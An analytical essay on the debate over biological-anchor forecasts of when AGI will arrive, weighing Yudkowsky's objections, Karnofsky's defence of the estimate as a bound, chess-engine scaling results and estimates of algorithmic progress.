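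Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter on the essay, asked what it means to state AGI's compute requirement in terms of 2020 methods, a difficulty the formula leaves out. A brain-sized network trained with modern algorithms might not perform like a brain, and future algorithms might use compute completely differently. If 2020 methods could not produce AGI with any amount of compute, there would be no finite requirement for algorithmic progress to reduce. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough, and said Cotra thought there was a 50% chance that it would be. He added that he did not think forecasters should put much weight on the brain-sized network.

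Yudkowsky shared Kosoy's doubt. He mostly suspected that a GPT model scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Developers never tested scaling alone, because they changed their methods as they scaled up. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) attributes much of the later speed-up to letting models do more computation while answering. Kosoy's objection is a good reason not to treat the requirement as a single definite number. A forecaster can reserve some probability for the case in which no amount of compute is enough, and still use the brain's figure to inform the rest of her distribution.

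### Worthless, or too high?

Yudkowsky says that the estimate is predictably too high as well as irrelevant. Cotra assumed that developers would train a brain-sized network by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to a network's parameters to reduce its errors. Yudkowsky argues that knowledge accumulates and that researchers are always looking for methods that need less computing power. By 2050 they would have had three decades to find one.

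The imagined Open Philanthropy points out that these criticisms conflict. If its method would work, the estimate is a rough ceiling on the compute AGI requires, which is useful information. If the method might fail, or might need far more compute than the model allows, Yudkowsky cannot say that the estimate is predictably too high. He admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The biological estimate alone "would tell us very little" about when AGI will arrive, but his own model of AI, which does not depend on the estimate, makes Cotra's dates look too late.

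An estimate can be both uninformative and too high. Someone who sees the sun rise can tell that a stopped clock showing noon is fast, because the sun is independent evidence of the time. But Yudkowsky's argument that researchers will find methods that need less computing power depends on the method of building AGI that Cotra's estimate assumes. It predicts that researchers will improve on that method, so it shows that her figure is too high only if the method would have worked, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

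The imagined Open Philanthropy also objects that the same reasoning, applied in 1988, would have implied that AGI would arrive before Moravec's date of 2010, because engineers would find better methods than biology's. Instead, AI developers moved to methods that take enormous amounts of computation to train, which Moravec could not have foreseen. Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight, and recalls that he once spray-painted "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt. The criticism counts against the claim that biological estimates are predictably too high, and supports his revised view that they provide little information about the date.

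In the 2025 discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky summarised his original reply to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He said he had added that her dates were too late only in case she insisted that a good Bayesian should say which way an estimate was wrong, a demand he thought fair. Another participant suggested that he should have predicted only that, if AGI did come late, it would not be for Cotra's reasons. One reader doubted that his position had ever been simply "I don't know", and pointed to a half-joking bet he had made in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 2030.

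Near the end of the original essay, Yudkowsky offers a better way to use biology to anyone who insists on using it. He suggests that in 1960, the method of producing AGI on an unlimited computer that needed the least computation might have been to rerun evolution, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent has since reduced the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and further discoveries should move it closer to the computation used by a single brain. He describes this as a spectrum between two bad anchors, which at least lets a forecaster notice that the requirement is changing.

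On this picture, the anchors do provide some information, because they mark the ends of the range. A fall of ten orders of magnitude in the 60 years to 2020 also implies a halving about every 1.8 years, slightly faster than the two to three years that Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky would not endorse this calculation, because he offered 1960 only as an illustration and warns against extrapolating the movement to find a date. He also says the argument is for people who are going to make the mistake anyway, and that his own guide to where progress can go is the 1995 home computer.

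Kokotajlo replied that Cotra's framework already did this. Her anchors do cover a similar range, and her requirement falls every year. The main difference is that her model treats progress as smooth. Yudkowsky doubted that a smooth rate fitted AI's history, including the development of Go programs. Kokotajlo also expected uneven progress, with ordinary progress probably slower than a halving every 2.5 years, and occasional breakthroughs that made the average faster and the timing hard to predict. Such breakthroughs would make a date less certain, but the starting point would still matter.

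### An error of reasoning or a lack of evidence

By 2025, Yudkowsky was emphasising more how Open Philanthropy came to believe the estimate. He called its beliefs about AI "invalidly arrived-at". In a thread under *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate* (2025), he wrote that critics had recognised the problem with biological anchors at the time. He blamed the method's appeal on social pressure, arguing that people who want to get along with moderate colleagues end up with moderate-sounding beliefs, such as AGI in 2050.

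A defender of Yudkowsky in that thread took him to be accusing Cotra of a flaw in her reasoning that people could in principle have found in 2020. The defender distinguished this from a sensible forecast that turns out wrong because the forecaster lacked information. Another participant objected that such flaws always look obvious in hindsight. This participant had thought about many of these questions before 2020 and had not found the answer obvious. Someone else did not think the report looked foolish even in retrospect.

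The forecast date alone cannot show whether the compute estimate carries information. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the largest error Alexander found was in Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which was based on the history of AI rather than on biology. The biological anchors are harder to check, because that would require knowing how much compute AGI takes.

*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* argues in more detail that the method was at fault. It compares Cotra's approach with the rough estimates people make by multiplying several guesses together. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the answer is typically off by a factor of four to five. But one guess with no connection to reality is enough to ruin the result. Averaging several estimates does not help if the process that produced them is faulty.

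The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation. Its author considers the worms' computation plainly irrelevant to how humans evolved, and thinks Cotra's decision to include it should make readers doubt her other anchors. He or she argues that a prime minister should likewise distrust an economist whose worst case for growth is the return of Christ and whose best case is the arrival of aliens, even if the two cases cancel out.

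Cotra's guesses were certainly much rougher than a factor of two. If five of them were each off by a factor of a thousand, the total would typically be off by almost seven orders of magnitude, or about 12 years at the growth rate used above. An estimate that rough is weak evidence, but it would be no evidence only if the guesses had no connection with what AGI requires, and the worm example does not show that. Worms may be a poor measure of the search that produced human intelligence, but the anchors based on a single brain do not depend on worms. Alexander pointed out that keeping only the most plausible of those anchors barely changes the forecast.

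A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* explained how bad reasoning could make an estimate almost worthless as evidence. People are more likely to come up with good arguments for a given year if AGI is going to arrive then, but they will come up with crazy arguments for that year either way. A crazy argument therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change anyone's mind. The defender of the anchors accepted this but denied that it applied to Cotra's work. They thought her work had a "medium" probability of being a generally good framework, though many of its details would change.

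The argument applies better to some parts of her work than to others. Yudkowsky suspected that her model had enough adjustable inputs to produce a date about thirty years away, which forecasters find reasonable whatever the facts. That is a fair suspicion about the published median. It is much less plausible for the estimate of the brain's computing power, because neuroscientists counted synapses and measured how often neurons fire for reasons unrelated to AI forecasts.

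## Whether compute drives AI progress enough to make the estimate relevant

Knowing exactly how much compute AGI requires would be little help in predicting when it will arrive if compute had little to do with how fast AI improves. The case for compute-matching estimates therefore depends on the empirical premise that AI systems become more capable as developers use more compute, and that the connection is close enough for knowing the requirement to help narrow down the year. Other factors can matter too, as long as a developer with a millionth of the required compute is much less likely to build AGI than one with all of it.

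Yudkowsky agrees that more compute makes AGI easier to build, but he objects that knowledge matters too and that nobody can graph it. Defenders of compute estimates respond by treating new knowledge as a reduction in the compute required, so that better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same task by some measurable factor each year. That works only if knowledge and compute can substitute for each other at a fairly steady rate.

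### Compute, labour and knowledge

In the discussion of *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Carl Shulman, who studies how advanced AI might develop, argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has grown by many orders of magnitude over the history of AI, while the human labour spent on AI and its supporting software has grown by only a few. He would also include labour and time in a forecast. But he thought that compute also helps researchers indirectly, by letting them run more experiments, and that many advances in software are ways of using bigger machines.

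Vanessa Kosoy objected that this compares the wrong things. The labour researchers put in during a year determines how much knowledge they add, so knowledge accumulates even if the amount of labour stays the same. A team that never grows but makes its algorithms 30% more efficient every year will have made them almost 14 times more efficient after a decade. It would be wrong to conclude from the team's constant size that its labour contributed nothing.

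Her objection defeats the simple argument that the input that grew most must have contributed most to progress. Shulman replied that if compute and labour had grown in perfect step, their history could not show which contributed more, but that there were other ways to separate their effects. Researchers can run old software on new machines and new software on old ones. They can also study abrupt changes in hardware, such as when graphics chips became available for general computing. He thought such comparisons tended to suggest that hardware had contributed more to progress than software.

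Shulman argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that labour and compute may eventually become hard to tell apart. Once an AI system can do a human worker's job, anyone with twice as many computers can run two copies of it on different jobs. The supply of labour would then grow with the supply of compute. This is a good reply to Kosoy for the period after such systems exist, but AGI forecasts are mostly about the period before.

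### Old chess programs on new machines

Chess allows an unusually clean comparison of hardware and software because programs have competed for decades and their strength has a common measure, the Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76%. After a discussion with Shulman, Paul Christiano proposed an experiment in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran it well. He wanted to separate the effects of bigger computers, better software, and software that was merely better adapted to bigger computers. He suggested matching an old program against a new one twice, once on old hardware to find how little compute the new program needed to win, and once on new hardware to find how much the old one needed.

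A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as Hippke ran many such matches. Christiano used some of the results to estimate how much less a team could have spent on compute and still won the 1995 world computer chess championship. Modern software would have cut the spending about 50-fold, and modern hardware would have cut it far more than 1,000-fold. By this measure, hardware progress was much more important, even though investment in software had grown faster. The 50-fold saving from software over about 20 years means that the compute needed to play at the 1995 level halved only about every three and a half years.

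Christiano then pointed out that the verdict reverses, and software looks far more important, if the target is the level of play in 2015. Someone with a 2015 computer and 1995 software could not reach that level, and more computers would hardly help, because the old programs could not make good use of them.

The figures in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) show that better software can improve a chess program far more than faster hardware. Hippke played 1,911 games on a modern server between Stockfish 13, a leading program of 2021, and Rebel 6, a strong program from the mid-1990s, with equal computing power. Rebel drew 18 and won none, which put it about 941 rating points behind. Moving Rebel from a 1994 home computer to the server had given it about 200 times more compute but raised its rating by only 274 points. If every further 200-fold increase added another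 274 points, Rebel would need about 10^8 times more compute to catch up with Stockfish. This estimate is very rough and probably too low, because each increase in compute tends to help less than the last.

| Programs compared | Years apart | Compute the new program saves in matching the old one | Extra compute the old program needs to match the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 | 8 | About 30 times | About 32 times |
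| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | About 25 | About 800 times | Roughly 10^8 times, by extrapolation |

The two ways of measuring software progress agree closely over eight years, although Hippke's figure of 30 comes from only ten games. Over 25 years they differ by a factor of about 100,000. The share of the improvement in ratings that is due to hardware also changes with the period measured. Hippke put it at about half over ten years and 22% over 25, and concluded that no fixed percentage was a good answer.

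AGI forecasters are in the position of someone in 1995 asking about 2015. They want to know how much compute today's methods would need to reach a level that nobody has reached, and old methods do worst when used to reach later levels of performance. Lowering the estimate at a steady rate to account for better algorithms may work well for a few years ahead, but the chess results suggest that it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude over several decades.

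### Algorithms that profit from compute only over a limited range

Mark Xu, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, offered an explanation. Each algorithm has a range in which more compute improves it, and above that range the returns fall steeply. Within the old algorithm's range, a new one may not be much better. Xu guessed that with little compute, the search methods of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, might beat traditional ones by only about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would. New algorithms help mainly because their range extends further, so developers can keep getting better results from bigger machines. Xu therefore credited most of the improvement to compute, even though developers needed new algorithms to use it.

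Hippke's measurements of a single program fit this well. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), Hippke played Stockfish 8 against copies of itself with half as much thinking time. Doubling the program's compute added 335 rating points when it examined about 4,300 positions per move, but only 14 when it examined about 8.7 million. Hippke found elsewhere that matches between versions of the same program exaggerate rating differences, but this could not account for such a large drop.

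Yudkowsky describes the history of machine learning in much the same way. In 2006 and 2007 programmers competed for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models. The team did not train one larger model instead because nobody then had a standard way of turning much more compute into much better results. He adds that an observer could have guessed early on that support vector machines, a popular method at the time, would never lead to AGI, because they too stopped improving. He and Xu agree that the method that produces AGI will have to be able to benefit from a great deal of compute.

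Kosoy and Xu disagree about what follows for the anchors. Xu's account depends on performance rising smoothly with compute even as researchers switch to completely different algorithms. Kosoy challenged this weak point, saying she saw no reason why performance should rise that way. Unless it does, her doubt about Cotra's anchors, which state the compute needed for AGI in terms of 2020 methods, still stands.

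Xu replied that the exchange rate between old and new compute could still change at a fairly predictable pace. A forecaster could then state how much 2020 compute AGI would require and lower that figure each year, and the main difficulty would be estimating the initial figure. Kosoy asked what was being exchanged. Elo ratings let researchers say that two very different chess programs are equally good, but she doubted that anyone had a "real life elo" for AI systems in general.

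The record in chess gives Xu some support. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the growth in the best programs' ratings as linear, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The jump came partly from new hardware and partly from better software, although Hippke suspects it was a quirk of the rating list. The trend held fairly steady even though the programs changed a great deal over this period. This regularity is useful to a forecaster, but it doesn't show that a fixed amount of compute produces a fixed amount of skill.

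AI researchers now have something closer to a general rating than they did in 2021. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, in September 2026. But the model led on mathematics and not on software engineering. Two systems with the same score can therefore have different strengths, so the compute needed to reach a given score is less definite than the compute needed to reach a given chess rating.

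### Playing Go with the methods of 2006

Yudkowsky proposed testing Cotra's method on the past. She assumed that better algorithms halve the compute a task requires every two to three years. If that had always been true, he argued, researchers using only the technology of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much compute as AlphaGo used about a decade later, after three or four halvings. In 2006 researchers were only starting to find ways of training networks more than a few layers deep. Similarly, researchers without the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, or any technique invented after 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with about twice its compute. He plainly expected readers to find both claims absurd.

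KataGo, a modern Go program, can play at the level of a strong amateur on a single processor core while barely searching ahead. A commenter on Christiano's proposal claimed, without giving a source, that older programs cannot reach that level even on large computing clusters. If this is right, 16 times as much compute would have been far too little. But the same commenter thought that neural networks had transformed Go mainly because new hardware made them practical, which is closer to Shulman's view than to Yudkowsky's.

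Cotra replied that her model does not hold the technology fixed. She defines the compute a task requires in a given year as what a good team starting that year would need. The team would be perhaps the size of AlphaGo's and would have two to five years of dedicated effort. It could spend any amount of money, even more than exists in the world, and buy computing power at the starting year's price. The difficulty of the task is the smallest budget with which the team's best plan would succeed, and the compute requirement is the part of that budget spent on compute. She admitted that the definition was convoluted, but said it was the best she had found after about ten hours of thought. She thought such a team could have matched GPT-2 a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was unsure of the ratios.

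This answers the objection as Yudkowsky stated it. A team that started in 2006 with unlimited computing power could have tried thousands of ways of training deep networks and might have discovered by 2011 what the rest of the field discovered later. Its success would not show what the methods of 2006 could do by themselves.

The reply creates two problems, however. Nobody can run the experiment, so past results can no longer directly confirm or refute the rate of improvement. The definition also does not match the evidence Cotra used to estimate that rate. Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her explanation of her main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown. They trained six image-recognition networks, dating from 2012 to 2019, until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the best network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute required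 had halved about every 16 months.

These methods were already finished, so a team had nothing to invent, and the target was a level researchers had reached in 2012. The chess equivalent is asking how little compute a modern program would need to win the 1995 championship. Cotra needed to know the opposite, which is how much compute older methods would need to reach a new level. Yudkowsky was therefore right to suspect that a steady halving of compute requirements would fit history badly for hard new tasks, even though he misdescribed her claim in his two examples.

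### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra suspected that the image-recognition study overstated progress, because researchers can directly optimise their methods for a narrow test but not for a transformative system. She therefore assumed a slower rate. According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed varies tenfold between tasks. Progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and faster on hard ones.

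More recent estimates are higher and vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of 3 a year, a figure Alexander takes from a review by the analyst John Crox. Ho and colleagues (December 2025) put the factor at about 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. In the same month, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a range of 16 to 60 for what it calls catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to repeat something another developer has already done.

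The table shows how these rates would affect a forecast. It assumes that developers' physical compute grows by 3.6 times a year, as it did in the early 2020s according to Epoch AI, and that AGI requires twelve orders of magnitude more effective compute than GPT-3.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Basis of the rate | Years to gain twelve orders of magnitude | Shift in the date if the anchor is wrong by a factor of 1,000 |
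|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no gain) | Low end of Ho and colleagues' range | 21.6 | 5.4 years |
| 1.7 times | Image recognition, 2012 to 2019 | 15.2 | 3.8 years |
| 3 times | Epoch AI's figure | 11.6 | 2.9 years |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 9.0 | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | Low end for catch-up progress | 6.8 | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | High end for catch-up progress | 5.1 | 1.3 years |

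For a single anchor, the date can move by more than 16 years depending on the rate, while a thousandfold error in the anchor moves it by at most five and a half years. Studying algorithmic progress would therefore improve the forecast much more than refining estimates of the brain's synapse count. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* likewise says the debate over when AGI will arrive depends enormously on software.

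The choice of anchor affects the forecast at every rate in the table, because a higher compute requirement always means a later date. But the choice matters less the faster algorithms improve. For example, the 23-year gap between Cotra's lifetime and evolution medians shrinks to less than six years if algorithms improve 60-fold each year.

Catch-up progress is probably faster than progress at the frontier, because the later developer knows that the goal is possible and has some idea of what worked. It may also be able to train its system on a stronger system's answers. Epoch AI's essay mentions the Chinese company DeepSeek, which seemed to catch up with OpenAI's o1 within months while using less compute. The first developer to build AGI will have nobody to copy, so the rates of 16 to 60 are more useful for predicting how quickly others will follow than for predicting when the first system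 will be built.

Some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures an improvement by how much compute it saves in reaching the same level of error. Three well-known techniques that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5 in a small model. Improvements that depend on scale can reduce it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more, but only for developers with enough compute to benefit.

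This strengthens Shulman's case, because some of what forecasters count as better software would not have appeared without bigger computers. Epoch AI estimates that physical compute accounts for about 54% of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude, and algorithms for the other 46%. If many of the algorithmic gains depend on scale, compute's real share is larger. Algorithmic progress would probably slow if developers stopped buying more compute.

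But scale-dependent gains are a problem for Cotra's anchors because her method needs a single conversion rate between compute used with 2020 methods and compute used with later ones. If a new technique cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small training run and 50 in a very large one, the rate depends on the size of the run, and nobody can measure it at 10^35 FLOP. The forecast date would also be sensitive to individual discoveries. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that leading AI companies often find improvements worth a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. If efficiency ordinarily improves threefold each year, one tenfold improvement is equivalent to about two years of progress.

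### What became of mixture-of-experts

Yudkowsky gave mixture-of-experts models as an example of the kind of change he thought would spoil Cotra's calculation. These models divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each input. He did not expect the technique to lead anywhere, but he argued that even a small shift of this kind, well within deep learning, would make her figures obsolete if it cut costs by more than half every two years.

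Leading AI developers have since adopted mixture-of-experts designs. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, or fragment of text. By Epoch AI's figures, algorithms as a whole have improved by a factor of 9 every two years, much faster than Yudkowsky's threshold of a factor of 2. These figures do not show how much of the improvement was due to mixture-of-experts.

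The change does invalidate Cotra's method of estimating a model's number of parameters from its computation per second, and its training data from its parameters. V3 has about 18 times as many parameters as it uses at a time. If a forecaster counts all of them, Cotra's formula implies that a model doing the same amount of computation needs about ten times as many training examples, and so ten times as much compute, even though developers adopted the technique to save compute.

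Yudkowsky had warned that Cotra's parameter estimates might not describe any property of the first successful design, and mixture-of-experts is a mild example of this. In her model, though, the resulting error is only a factor of ten. That would shift the forecast by less than two years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute she expected, and by about one year at the faster growth Epoch AI has measured since.

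## Whether the estimate works as a bound

An estimate based on the wrong method of building AGI can still be useful if the method would work. Researchers may find a faster method, so the estimate is a poor guess at when AGI will arrive but a much better guess at how late it might arrive. Karnofsky defends Cotra's estimate on these grounds. He distinguishes pinpointing the most likely arrival date of transformative AI from bounding that date, which means saying by when it would be surprising if transformative AI had not arrived.

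His example of pinpointing is a climate model. As he understands it, climate scientists make a best guess at every major factor that could push the temperature up or down, and combine the guesses into a prediction. Cotra's model leaves out factors that he considers almost certain to matter. Some could slow development. Developers have to hire researchers, run experiments and find ways for a system to practise the key tasks a huge number of times, and trial and error may not be enough to learn some tasks. Other omitted factors could speed development up. A breakthrough in algorithms, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, could make most of the trial and error unnecessary. Profitable AI products could also attract investment that speeds up research and produces more profitable products.

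Karnofsky expects narrow AI systems to spread through the economy, bringing in data and money, and to take on increasingly broad work until some combination of them automates enough of science to be transformative. He doesn't expect this route to involve the single giant training run whose cost Cotra estimated. He uses that cost as a guide to what developers could fall back on if they found nothing better.

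### "That route or any cheaper route"

Cotra had made the same argument in her report. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she wrote that once developers can afford the route she describes, "it is plausible that somebody develops it through that route or any cheaper route". She included even methods unrelated to modern machine learning. If her route works and she has its cost right, her probabilities should be too low, because they count only one way of succeeding. Some of her technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were too low. Cotra thought that other errors pushed in the opposite direction, and decided to treat her result as "a rough central estimate".

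A route to AGI opens only when everything it requires is ready, and AGI arrives when somebody completes the first route that works. Suppose the compute for Cotra's route becomes affordable in 2055, but nobody can build a suitable training environment until 2070. That route then opens in 2070, but AGI arrives in 2045 if another team succeeds with a cheaper method that year. The date when compute becomes affordable is therefore an upper bound only if everything else the route requires is ready by then.

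Many forecasters seem to doubt that transformative AI will arrive by the time the estimated computing power becomes affordable. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament expected transformative AI later than Cotra's model implied when given their own forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms. If they had treated the date of affordability as an upper bound, their overall forecasts should have been earlier than the model's.

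### Karnofsky's three dates

In 2021 Karnofsky gave probabilities for three dates. He also gave the range outside which he would struggle to understand another person's view.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | About 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

By 2060, on Cotra's projections, developers could afford arguably the biggest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They could train models ten times the size of a brain on tasks where each attempt takes a great deal of computation. They would also have had 40 years to improve algorithms and collect data. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if all this were not enough. He would normally take that to mean a 60% to 65% probability that it would be, but he lowered his estimate to 50% because he thinks such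 a claim carries a burden of proof. Anyone who went below 25% would have to explain why so much time and compute would fail. He thought more than 75% was a lot of confidence to have about an event 40 years away that did not feel close.

By 2100 developers could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. They would also have had 80 years to work on AI, longer than programmable digital computers had existed when that period began. His figures for 2060 and 2100 imply that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2060, it has only a one in three chance of arriving by 2100. A chance that low makes sense even with such abundant compute, because the most likely explanation for the delay would be that something other than compute was missing.

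He relied less on the bound in his judgement about 2036. Cotra described plausible scenarios in which developers could afford the necessary training by then, and he thought she somewhat understated the chance that an investment boom would reinforce itself. But every case he had heard for such an early date required several uncertain things to go right. If long-horizon tasks proved important, there would probably not be enough compute. Even with enough compute, 15 years might be too short to assemble the training data and environments.

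### A trillion times more compute

The bound depends on whether brute force would work. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) made that question more concrete. He imagined that in 2016 all computers became a trillion times faster (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs), with memory and bandwidth to match, and asked whether researchers would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. A project that actually used 10^23 FLOP, such as GPT-3, would have had 10^35.

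He described five things they might have built:

- a game-playing system the size of a human brain, trained on tens of thousands of games and the text of the internet
- a vastly larger GPT model, with many copies dividing up tasks and checking one another's work
- a simulated world in which intelligence could evolve
- software that designed machines by testing huge numbers of variations in detailed simulations
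- a rough simulation of a scanned brain, with the unknown details filled in at random and improved by selection

Kokotajlo thought there was a 90% chance that such projects would have produced transformative AI. Cotra gave 10^35 FLOP only about a 50% chance of being enough. Kokotajlo meant the thought experiment to show that anyone who agrees with Cotra has to explain why all five projects would probably fail. He calculated that raising her 50% to 80% would bring her median date forward by about ten years, to a little after 2040.

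Having five projects helps less than it seems to, because they could all fail for the same reason. If each had an independent 40% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be 92%. One reader pointed out that the brain-simulation method, applied to a nematode with 302 neurons, should cost about $3, and asked why nobody had managed it. The reader suspected that every project involved details that would prove very hard to get right and that nobody could identify without trying. If so, the chance that at least one would succeed might not be far above 40%. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's genes may specify each of its few neurons individually, which would make it harder to copy, neuron for neuron, than a human brain. He also thought it was easier to build something that worked than to reproduce nature exactly.

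The more obvious problem with the simulated world is that researchers with 10^35 FLOP would have to be a million times more efficient than evolution, whose computation Cotra put at 10^41 FLOP. After discussing the experiment with others, Kokotajlo gave his own reasons why twelve orders of magnitude might not be enough. One was that language models might stop improving as they get larger, and he put the chance of this happening within the first six orders of magnitude at perhaps 20%.

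### Yudkowsky's prediction about GPT

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imagined Open Philanthropy asks whether its figure is at least a soft upper bound, meaning that the true answer is probably lower. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the method can work at all. He repeats his suspicion that the exact GPT architecture, scaled up to human size, would level off not far beyond GPT-3, performing as he imagined GPT-4 would, but not much better.

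Karnofsky considered this the only part of the essay that addressed the bounding argument. He did not think the exact GPT architecture would produce transformative AI either, but he thought something not far from it probably would, given enough compute and a few more decades of innovation.

Later models test these two claims differently because their improvements came from several sources. One is pretraining, the initial stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Another is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Newer models also use extra computation at run time to reason at length before they answer.

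In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander finds only one sudden change in the trend after Cotra's report, around 2024, when developers introduced this extra computation at run time. The years before then are therefore the fairest test of larger pretraining. Models improved greatly in those years, and the measured relationship between compute and performance mostly held. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was far more capable than GPT-3, but this does not quite refute Yudkowsky, who had allowed for about one more step beyond GPT-3.

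Models have since become much more capable than GPT-4, but developers were by then combining larger pretraining with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so the later gains do not show how far pretraining alone could have gone. Developers also did not scale pretraining to the size he specified, so his literal prediction remains largely untested. Cotra's brain-sized model would have had about 450 times as many parameters as DeepSeek's V3.

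Yudkowsky's expectation of a new paradigm has held up much less well as an objection to the bound. In July 2020 Cotra had already described training a language model on text and then improving it by reinforcement learning, with rewards for writing code that ran without errors and passed its tests. Gains from reinforcement learning therefore support the kind of route she had in mind, though they are little evidence about the exact GPT architecture. Reasoning at run time is harder to classify, because her anchors measure training compute. Alexander thinks it was too small a change to be the paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

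Alexander also credits Yudkowsky with a good argument for dates before 2050. Either deep learning would pay off quickly, or researchers would find something better in the meantime. This argument has the same form as Cotra's "that route or any cheaper route". Alexander thinks deep learning did pay off quickly. Progress could still stall before AGI, but a forecaster in 2026 has better reason to expect the expensive route to work than one in 2021 had.

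### Data, environments and continued growth

Even a working method needs data to train on. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply called GPT-3 a lucky case, because people had already written huge amounts of text and a model could learn by predicting the next word. For other important tasks, the commenter argued, there might be no useful data to train on with extra compute. Another commenter answered that money can buy data. A company that spent $10 billion on compute for one training run could, for another $1 billion, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to build environments and collect examples. The first commenter agreed about tasks like translation, but thought these tasks are familiar precisely because their data are easy to produce, and saw little reason to expect the same of transformative tasks.

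So far the optimist has been closer to the truth. Alexander reports that by early 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were progressing through those that take hours. A lack of data had evidently not stopped them on tasks of that length. Much longer tasks could be different. Cotra noted that in long-horizon training a model would have to process thousands of inputs a second, or the training would take too long. At a thousand times human speed, a year of experience takes about nine hours. A real company could not run that fast, so developers would need simulated ones good enough for the lessons to carry over.

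The bound also assumes that compute continues to get cheaper. In March 2022 Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, raised much the same objection as nostalgebraist. In *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022), Karnofsky pointed to a conservative version of Cotra's forecast, in which hardware efficiency doubles every 3.5 years and stops improving after four orders of magnitude. Several other assumptions are also more cautious, but this version still gives a 50% chance by 2100. He added that developers would put more effort into software if hardware improved slowly, so a forecaster who assumes slower hardware progress should not leave the software assumptions unchanged.

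This is a good answer to the claim that slower hardware alone would push the median past 2100. It is a weaker defence of the bound, because a date with an even chance of being missed is hardly a bound. Barnett later worked on Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which needs no biological anchor. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance changes with compute and data, to bound the compute that a transformative model would require. Turning that bound into a date still requires forecasts of spending, prices and algorithmic progress.

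Cotra's evolution anchor may not be an upper bound, even though evolution did produce general intelligence, because it counts only the computation performed by nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that anyone repeating evolution would also have to simulate the environment, which would take much more computation than storing text or running an Atari game. One of Karnofsky's critics thought that including all the relevant detail in the simulation would give a true upper bound, but one too large to be relevant to forecasts. Karnofsky answered that the evolution anchor still implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That figure uses Cotra's total, so it leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment.

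### How a bound changes a forecast

A bound counts against very late dates without favouring any particular earlier one, whereas a central estimate counts against dates on both sides of it.

Suppose a forecaster in 2021 has the background distribution in the second column of the table below. She learns of a brute-force route to AGI that will become affordable between 2061 and 2100. She is 80% confident that it would work and that somebody would complete it by 2100 if AGI had not already arrived. AGI can then arrive after 2100 only if all the other routes take that long and the brute-force route fails. If these are independent, the probability is 50% × 20%, or 10%.

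The last column shows the result if she had instead found a central estimate near 2050. The calculation assumes that she was three times as likely to find this estimate if AGI arrives between 2041 and 2060 as if it arrives in either of the neighbouring periods. It also assumes that she was half as likely to find it if AGI arrives after 2100 as if it arrives in either of those neighbouring periods.

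| AGI arrives | Background distribution | With the 80% bound | With a central estimate near 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2040 | 15% | 15% | 14% |
| 2041 to 2060 | 15% | 15% | 43% |
| 2061 to 2100 | 20% | 60% | 19% |
| After 2100 or never | 50% | 10% | 24% |

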